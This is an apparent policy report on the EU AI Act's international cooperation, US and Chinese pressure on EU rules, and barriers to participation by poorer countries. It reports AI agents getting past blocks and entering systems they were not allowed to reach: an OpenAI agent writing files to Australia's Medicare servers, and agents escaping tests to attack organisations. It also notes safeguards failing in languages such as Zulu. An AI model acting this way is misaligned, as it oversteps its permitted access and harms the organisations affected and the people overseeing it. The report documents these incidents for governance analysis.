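The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). The guide is for external evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically. They should first write down what they want to measure and why, then check that the test measures it. They should also try to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses half the questions will score low even if it could answer them, so evaluators may need to reword the prompts and record each change. They should also compare a sample of the automated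 grades with human judgements.

The guide draws on both American and European work, but it builds mostly on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. A footnote cites the Code's requirement that tests be valid and reproducible, so evaluators in Singapore or Nairobi may learn of the EU's rules from it. The guide has no legal force under the AI Act.

The guide also excludes tests of agents, adversarial testing of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, which make up much of what the AI Office most needs. AISI reports that the members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents. That guidance would be more useful to the AI Office than the first guide, because agents caused the incidents that the Office spent the autumn of 2026 asking about.

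### Agreements with individual governments

The Commission also deals with governments one at a time. Its arrangements with six likely partners differ a good deal.

| Partner | Main text | What it covers on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Administrative arrangement, November 2024 | Sharing information, joint testing, tools and benchmarks |
| Canada | Memorandum of understanding, December 2025 | Mostly the use of AI, computing infrastructure and research |
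| Japan | Digital Partnership, 2022 | Regular talks, with contact between the AI Office and Japan's institute as an aim |
| South Korea | Digital Partnership, 2022 | General talks on AI |
| India | Joint statement, February 2025 | Closer contact between the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated public text on AI safety, as far as is known | Contact through the network |

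Only the arrangement with Singapore is mainly about the safety of general-purpose models. The Commission's technology department signed it with Singapore's digital ministry, and the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute are responsible for the work. Singapore helped to lead all three of the network's joint tests, so the cooperation is real, but the two sides might well have done the same work through the network without the arrangement.

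The EU's partnerships with Japan and South Korea predate the AI Office and both countries' safety institutes. Later joint statements with Japan mention the AI Office and the Japanese institute, but the aims they set out don't entitle either body to the other's test methods. Canada's memorandum is more recent and is mostly about getting businesses and public services to use AI. Japan, South Korea and Canada already meet the AI Office in the network. India doesn't, so it would gain more from a direct link, but its joint statement with the EU covers only closer cooperation and exchanging information on research questions.

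None of these texts appears to provide for lending staff. The AI Office can't normally hire citizens of these countries, so it would benefit from borrowing an experienced tester for a year.

### What the AI Office and the British institute each have

The UK AI Security Institute would be the most useful partner because it is strong in areas where the AI Office is weak. It has tested frontier models before release for three years and found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests.

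The British institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer assume it will get early access.

A phone call from Washington can't remove the AI Office's legal power to demand documents and access, but the Office's powers are clearest only after a model is released. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports the New York Times's finding that the Act's exemption for testing before release left enforcement over the Hugging Face breach unclear. The British institute sees models before release, with developers' consent.

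Combining the British institute's access with a regulator's power to fine would be difficult. Companies give the institute access partly because it can't fine them, and they might stop cooperating if it passed its findings to a regulator that can. Sharing test methods doesn't carry this risk, which may be why governments have mostly limited themselves to that.

### Cooperation that bypasses Brussels

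Britain has meanwhile been making agreements with other countries, and on 13 October 2026 it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries' safety institutes will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do and how to test them. The governments will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They have promised to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing but have not committed to either.

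A month later Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It covers AISI and AI Norway sharing good practice in testing and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The ministers committed only to "explore" these areas, and the statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

Neither text mentions the EU. Canada's is stronger because Canada and the UK already have a secure channel for sharing secrets, which the AI Office lacks with either country. Norway's is interesting because Norway is an observer on the AI Board, so its officials could bring British testing experience into discussions that British officials can't attend. The Board's duty of confidentiality would prevent them from reporting much back to London.

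These agreements don't necessarily weaken the EU. If Britain and Canada agree on a good way to test AI models for cyber abilities and publish it, the AI Office can use it too. The EU would mainly miss out on sensitive findings that its partners share only among themselves.

### What Article 78 lets the AI Office share

Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what the EU side can share. It requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and security interests. Most of what a company sends the AI Office about a frontier model probably falls into at least one of these categories.

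The article leaves intact the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It also allows the Commission and member states to give confidential information to "regulatory authorities of third countries", but only if the exchange is necessary, it respects international and trade agreements, and the foreign authority is covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees enough protection.

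The word "regulatory" could exclude the British institute and most of the network's other members, because they don't regulate anyone. Even with a confidentiality arrangement in place, the Commission might have to send a document to another British authority or interpret "regulatory" broadly. A commitment to "exchange information", like the one with Singapore, doesn't clearly meet the standard either, because the article requires guaranteed confidentiality.

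Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to authorities. Trade secrets are a good reason to limit publication but a weaker reason to withhold information from regulators. The criticism goes too far for foreign regulators, since the Act provides for confidential exchange with them, but the arrangements needed to use that provision are missing.

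### An example: the Australian Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated blocks, entered non-public parts of the statistics service for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody is known to have lost personal data.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the affected agency, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). In July, before the Australian government knew of the breach,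 the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh spoke to SBS News about the Hugging Face incident for *'Literally terrifying'* and warned that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

The EU could have told Australia about the incident sooner only if the AI Office had known, and it probably didn't. There is no public evidence that OpenAI told the AI Office before it told Australia. The Code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But OpenAI described the agent's model as a research model, so it could argue that the exemption for testing before release applied. It could also argue that reading statistics files in Canberra wasn't serious enough to report.

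If OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office in late June, the quickest way to alert Australia would have been a short warning from the Office to its government that an AI agent had entered an Australian government health portal. Including the date would have let officials check their logs. The warning needn't have contained trade secrets, and Article 78 leaves room for warnings. But the article doesn't oblige the AI Office to warn a country outside the EU, and its reference to cross-border cooperation may have been written with member states in mind.

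OpenAI's full report would have been harder to share because Australia has no known confidentiality arrangement with the Commission for this purpose, and Services Australia, which runs government services, may not count as a regulatory authority. Australian and EU officials know each other from the testing network and could have phoned each other, but membership doesn't exempt anyone from the confidentiality rules. The simplest solution would have been for OpenAI to agree to the disclosure, though it could then just as easily have informed the Australian government itself.

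The EU may be more useful to Australia now, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the AI Office's October requests for information could help Australia judge whether the Medicare breach was part of a pattern and whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. Hollingworth reported that three other Australian government systems might have been affected, so Australia has good reason to ask for the answers. It would still need either a confidentiality arrangement or the companies' consent.

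The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, tentatively addresses this gap. Its signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. Nine countries signed, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, as did nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Australia nor the EU is listed as a signatory. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That complaint is hard to dispute on incidents, because no signatory has to tell another government anything by a particular date.

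### What the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe add

In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to assess risks, test their models and report on what they do. The EU takes part in the G7, so it and the member governments have already agreed on broad aims that overlap with those of the EU's Code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting scheme for companies that follow the G7 code.

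Companies report to the OECD voluntarily, and their reports contain far less information than the AI Office can demand. But the OECD reports are public, so an official in Canberra or Nairobi can read them without a confidentiality arrangement. The unredacted safety reports that signatories send to the AI Office stay within the Office.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) urged the AI Office to share its lessons from drafting the Code with the OECD and the network of safety institutes. It also proposed a public report on difficulties such as keeping an open consultation from becoming overcrowded. Sharing these lessons is one of the easier ways the Office could help foreign regulators, because lessons about procedure contain few trade secrets.

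The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a more binding form of cooperation through its convention on AI. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Countries outside Europe can also join, and Canada, Japan and the United States have signed. The convention provides for regular meetings of its parties and encourages them to exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A non-EU country that ratifies it takes part in those meetings as an equal party, a status no non-EU country has on the AI Board. The convention is less helpful for frontier safety, because it doesn't require anyone to test a model for cyber or biological risks or to share the results with another government.

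China takes part in few of these groups, but at least one exception is the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the scientific evidence. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists both an AI Office adviser and a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel also has members from Brazil, Chile and India. They advise on a scientific report, so their work has no direct effect on companies.

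### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

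In October Uuk passed on a Politico report that the EU had backed an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. The appeal is worded more cautiously, as a request for governments to explore the idea, and doesn't settle who would pay for the body or what it could demand from a company.

The number of signatories grew because the appeal stayed open. The launch list has 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, plus European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By early November it was about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

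Twelve of the 20 countries on the launch list are outside the EU, including Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. An institution of this kind could give them a say in international standards, whereas in Brussels they can only advise or comment. It could also provide the shared incident reporting that Australia lacked. But most of the companies it would need to check are based in the United States and China, which were not on the launch list. Without those two countries, it would have to rely on companies' consent, as the British institute does, or on its members' powers, among which the EU's are some of the strongest.

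Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November 2026, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to back it, according to Uuk. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said the EU is pursuing international cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain, which has no seat on the EU's AI Board, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of it, so the next attempt at a wider agreement may depend partly on the British government.

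## How do the United States and China affect the EU rules from outside?

The US government has opposed the EU's rules for general-purpose models since early 2025 and has reportedly asked the EU to suspend the whole AI Act. There is little sign that this pressure changed what frontier developers have to do. When the EU softened the Act in 2026, it mainly gave makers of high-risk systems more time and left the duties on frontier models almost unchanged. China's government has said very little in public about the rules, and no well-known Chinese developer has signed the Code.

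American companies have much more regular contact with the AI Office than their government seems to. Most signatories of the Code belong to a taskforce that discusses how to apply it, and since August 2026 the Office has also been sending providers formal questions.

### What has the US government asked for?

Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Chatham House reports that he called for "an international regulatory regime that fosters AI technology rather than strangles it". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act at the same summit but promised to cut red tape.

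The US diplomatic mission to the EU made more specific demands that April. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the mission wrote to the Commission and several European governments, saying the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. Neither side appears to have published the letter. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes the mission's main complaint: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." American technology companies had been making the same objection for months.

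The mission also asked the EU to pause the introduction of the entire AI Act until it had addressed the American concerns, according to *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Such a request would go far beyond a complaint about a voluntary code, but the claim rests on one anonymous source.

The Commission confirmed receiving the letter and stood by the Code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. It then missed the legal deadline of 2 May for the final text. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for longer consultations. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, attributed the delay to months of debate about matters outside the Act. The letter may have added to the delay, but it can't be the only cause, because the chairs were already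 about three weeks late with their third draft in March.

The dispute then became part of the trade talks. After the EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July 2025, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". In their joint statement of 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act.

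Four days later President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its economy. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. These threats mainly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, but they could have hurt Mistral, which had signed the Code.

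### Did the pressure change the rules?

| Rule | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Start of providers' duties | Stayed at 2 August 2025 |
| Start of fines and other enforcement powers | Stayed at 2 August 2026 |
| Publication of the Code | 69 days late |
| Large-scale discrimination, as a risk that companies must manage under the Code | Removed in March 2025 |
| Testing by external evaluators | Kept in the final Code, with exceptions |
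| The Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act | Removed in July 2026 |
| Main rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Removing large-scale discrimination weakened the Code, and lawmakers including Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, resisted the change. It came a month before the American letter, so the letter didn't cause it. Vance's speech came before the change, but so did a good deal of lobbying by companies, and their effects can't be separated using public evidence.

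The chairs' decision to keep the external testing duty suggests the opposite, because Ebers had argued that it went beyond the Act, which made it an obvious target for removal. It is unknown whether the US mission objected to this duty specifically.

The 2026 amending law removed the Commission's power to make a code binding, which clearly favours companies that refused to sign the Code, because the Commission can no longer extend it to them. Meta may welcome the change, but its duties under the Act are the same as before. There is no public evidence that the US government secured the change.

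The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave domestic reasons for the law as a whole. They said that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. They also softened companies' duty to improve their staff's understanding of AI, and extended some allowances for small businesses to slightly larger ones. One relaxation does apply to models, letting developers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

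The same law added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent (Sidley, *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026). The ban is hard to reconcile with the idea that the legislators were simply giving in to technology companies.

European businesses also pressed for changes, and in early July 2025 the heads of leading companies asked for a two-year pause of both the Act and the Code. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes growing support among governments: Sweden's prime minister wanted a formal pause, a Czech deputy minister wanted more time for companies, and Spain's digital minister backed streamlining. On general-purpose models, the EU turned down both its own companies and the American government. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI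 Office, replied, "The August 2 deadline will stand and be enforced."

European manufacturers did better on high-risk systems. In the 2026 negotiations the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed easing the rules on industrial AI, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The talks broke down at one point over AI built into products such as toys and medical devices, which has little to do with frontier models.

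Pressure from German industry explains the timing and content of the changes better than American threats do. If Washington had been setting the terms, the natural rules to postpone would have been those for frontier models, because American companies develop most of those models. Some critics still saw the final deal as a surrender to Big Tech, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. They have a point, since American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. Social Democrats in the German parliament had warned during the talks that the proposed changes would suit foreign companies better than European ones, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

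American pressure could still have worked less visibly. Haeck noted in May 2025 that the Commission needed a text that both large technology companies and the Trump administration could tolerate. Drafters who know this may leave out a demand before anyone objects, and comparing published texts wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Which companies signed, and what do they get?

Companies have their own leverage because the Code depends on their willingness to sign it. Google agreed to sign but warned that the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went too far and would hold back frontier models in Europe, according to Chatham House.

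xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission says it must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This is a better result for frontier safety than it may look, since xAI accepted the most demanding chapter. Meta has made no such commitment, so the AI Office has to assess whatever alternative measures it presents.

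Signatories can also choose to join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. It first met on 30 January 2026. Most signatories had joined by early February, according to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members discuss how to apply the Code, what new research means for it and what the Office expects of them. They can also comment on guidance the Office is preparing, but this doesn't replace its public consultations.

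The rules require only one Taskforce meeting a year, but the AI Office or the members can ask for more. The Taskforce had met four times by 17 July 2026. There appears to be no public record of a fifth meeting by early December, although the AI Office has promised to register meetings and publish short summaries that leave out commercial secrets. It has also published the Taskforce's rules and list of members.

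At the July meeting, the AI Office explained that providers could find risks that earlier tests had missed by studying how people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. It also explained what companies must tell copyright holders about the web crawlers that collect training data.

The most important topic for frontier safety was "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies have included in their safety frameworks in case a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. They reason that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, releasing another model with the same ability adds little risk. Several companies could use this argument in turn, each citing the one before. The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate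 safeguards.

Foreign governments and researchers have no seats on the Taskforce. It may collect views from third parties, such as an academic in Toronto or an AI safety institute, but they have no right to be heard. A foreign government could probably learn something from a company based in its country, within the limits of confidentiality. Researchers mostly have to rely on the summaries.

This also matters for the Code's future. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, share any update with signatories and invite them to sign it. By the next review, due by about mid-2027, the companies may have spent more than a year discussing the current text with the officials responsible for it.

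### What has the AI Office asked American companies since August 2026?

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach in the first year of the rules, before August 2026, as very cooperative. On 24 August the Office sent more demanding formal requests to check whether companies had prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

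According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, these safety questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers, and monitoring of models after release. The Office separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other companies' models.

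Meanwhile, the Office was looking into incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. One was the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

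OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked about the incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could eventually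 lead to a fine, but opening them would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around placing products on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions. But the Commission says that providers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.

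The Commission's interpretation makes more practical sense, because a model that breaks into someone else's computers does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. The Commission may also be able to avoid the exemption. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument is untested, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

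Even a successful case might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. Benifei thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more staff, expertise and political support to use it.

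The US government does not appear to have publicly protested these requests, possibly because the White House itself asked developers in September to hold back new models for American reviews. That makes it awkward to complain when the EU asks how the same companies test their models. A large fine on an American company could still lead the US to renew its trade threats of 2025.

The Commission has kept trying to win American support for international rules. By November it had failed to persuade Trump, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss AI governance with American legislators, but she expected progress to take time.

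### How has China responded?

No well-known Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot and Zhipu are all missing. They can comply with the law without signing, but they can't join the Taskforce unless they sign.

It is not publicly known which Chinese developers have appointed a representative in the EU. Some may not need one, because several release their models' weights openly and providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

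Some Chinese developers have probably received requests from the AI Office. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and Soares cites an Agence Europe report that more than 30 companies received them. The Commission has not published a list of the companies or said which replied, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese providers are cooperating.

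Chinese officials don't seem to have commented publicly on the Code or on the planned investigations. The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the investigations in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) by relaying a state television report based on American sources. The report mentioned concern about AI getting out of control but included no criticism of the EU and no official reaction. China's government has said more about global rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

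The EU and China discussed AI at their High-Level Digital Dialogue in September 2023, before the AI Act was final. They have no publicly known official dialogue on testing frontier models. Their experts meet in wider settings, such as the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, but this doesn't give the AI Office a Chinese counterpart to contact if a Chinese model causes a serious incident in Europe.

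So far China has affected the EU's rules mainly through competition. European businesses that lobbied for simpler rules in 2026 complained that red tape held them back against American and Asian rivals. Chinese developers could also influence how other companies apply the Code, even without signing it themselves. If one of them released a powerful model with weak safeguards, an American signatory might invoke its marginal-risk clause to justify releasing a similar model. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the circumstances were exceptional enough to allow this.

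## What keeps governments and researchers outside the EU from taking part?

In Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia, a lack of money, specialists and time probably keeps out more people than the EU's legal rules do. Britain and Kenya are both third countries under the AI Act, but only Britain has an institute that tests frontier models before release. Many governments in these regions also care more about using AI than about the risks of the strongest models, so they have little reason to assign scarce staff to discussions in Brussels.

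Many governments are also missing from AI governance efforts outside the EU. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count showing that 118 of the 193 UN members had joined none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven countries had joined all of them.

### Legal barriers

The EU's rules restrict organisations and governments most. A campaign group needed a presence in the EU to help write the Code, and a foreign government needs the AI Board's agreement to observe its meetings. An individual academic could help write the Code from anywhere, but experts from all third countries compete for 12 seats on the Scientific Panel.

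Some groups based outside the EU did take part. CAIDP, a digital policy group in Washington, joined the plenary and three of the four working groups. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group in London, joined other participants in complaining to the Commission that the third draft had made protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary (*Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). No group based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia seems to have published a similar account. Some may have taken part anyway, but there is no public list of participants by country.

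American law can also keep researchers outside the EU from taking part. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, notes that export controls may limit who can see sensitive test material in other countries. A qualified researcher in Jakarta who has been invited by the AI Office could still be barred from reading an American company's test.

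### Money and staff

Nobody paid the people who helped write the Code. The AI Office also offered no pay for work on its later code on labelling AI-generated content, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*.

European campaign groups had the legal right to take part, but they struggled too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. By contrast, SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that the five largest American technology companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. If a group in Brussels could barely keep up, one in Dhaka would have found it harder, even if it had been free to take part.

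Africa has 54 countries but very few people working on AI safety. They "can be counted on two hands", and most of them fit the work around another job, according to *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is an impression rather than a count, and it looks too low if it includes policy researchers, because *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions.

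*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. The British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK alone in 2024, employing more than 12,500 people. The paper attributes the shortage of audits to a lack of funding rather than ability, because people learn to audit when someone requires audits and pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but gives less than 0.5% of it, about $21 million at most, to oversight and governance.

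They work in auditing, so they would gain from the funding they recommend. The Brazilian figures still support their recommendation, because they show that a government with money for AI chose to spend almost none of it on oversight. But new money would take years to produce specialists. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe universities in poorer countries that lack specialist teachers, up-to-date courses and advanced computers, and lose talented people to better-paid jobs abroad. The Scientific Panel's one African member, Sahar Abdelnabi, is Egyptian and works in Germany.

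### Deadlines, language and distance

Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft of the Code, which is very little time for a small organisation in Maputo that has to read a dense English text, consult its partners in Portuguese and write a reply. According to Chatham House, some observers praised the openness of the drafting but thought that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. *Beyond Code* (2024) concluded that technical discussions and the dominance of business interests also held civil society groups back in the negotiations on the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

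More recent events have been somewhat easier to join. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (12 June 2026), the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence it should expect of external evaluators. The workshop was tentatively set for 15 July and was online, so nobody needed a visa or a flight. The subject mattered to testers outside Europe because strict criteria could exclude them from paid work under the Code.

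Time zones are mainly a problem for Latin America. A meeting that starts at 10 a.m. in Brussels in July starts at 11 a.m. in Nairobi and 1:30 p.m. in Delhi, but at 5 a.m. in São Paulo and 2 a.m. in Mexico City.

### Access to models and computing power

The AI Office most needs evidence from tests of frontier models, which outsiders from poorer countries are least able to provide. Safety institutes get early access to models through voluntary arrangements with the companies that develop them. Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that countries without an institute have neither this access nor the chance to influence what the institutes test for.

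In August 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states they looked at. Computing power is also scarce. Okolo and Raji report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States.

Comparing an institute in London with a regulator in Nairobi shows how little EU membership explains by itself:

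| | UK AI Security Institute | Communications Authority of Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Country's status under the AI Act | Third country | Third country |
| Country's seat on the AI Board | None known | None known |
| Country's role in the international testing network | Coordinator | Member |
| Access to unreleased frontier models | Yes, if developers agree | None known |
| Main work on AI | Tests frontier models and publishes free testing software | Runs a sandbox where companies try out AI products under supervision |

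According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the average safety institute has a budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. The AI spending of Kenya's authority does not appear to be public. Orembo, who helps draft Kenya's AI policy, welcomes its first steps but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models.

If the EU gave the British and Kenyan bodies seats on the AI Board, the British officials could bring three years of test results to their first meeting. The Kenyan officials would have less to say about what frontier models can do, but would know more than the British officials about how Kenyans use them. Membership still matters, because even a small EU country with no safety institute has a vote on the Board, which neither Britain nor Kenya can get.

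### Low priority and distrust

Many governments don't see frontier safety as their most urgent problem. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official speeches, press releases and statements by ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development. When officials discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and rarely mentioned the dangers of more capable frontier models. Morocco paid the most attention to the risks of advanced AI.

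The sample is small, and the findings rely on the authors' own reading of each text. But most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample probably overstates how much attention the continent's governments pay to AI risks.

Iluobe and Selvan think African governments are making a mistake, partly because decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. Their advice makes sense for the African Union or a large country such as Nigeria. But a ministry with two officials working on AI may well do more good by fixing a faulty welfare algorithm at home than by commenting on a European code about biological weapons. African participants made a similar point at a meeting in Cairo in November 2024. According to the OECD, they stressed that AI is more than the biggest frontier models and often favoured narrow tools built for local needs.

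Distrust is another barrier. In July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's delegate called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, as Orembo reports.

In *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, Musoni and Mabika say that some European companies in Africa have put the EU's data protection law ahead of the local one. Musoni and Mabika want to get away from "a 'standards-setter versus standards-taker' dynamic". African and European leaders who met in November 2025 promised to support trustworthy AI but agreed on no common framework. An invitation to comment on a text that Europeans have already drafted is unlikely to persuade many Africans that this dynamic has changed.

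### What does the EU miss without them?

The clearest loss is in languages. In the safety institutes' joint test of ten languages, models were consistently weakest at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, especially outside English. Automated graders disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator who relied on the automated grades could have unknowingly misjudged how safe the models were. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that researchers had earlier recorded GPT-4 giving advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu.

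This is a European problem too. Anyone in Europe can type a request in Zulu, so a safeguard that fails in Zulu fails everywhere.

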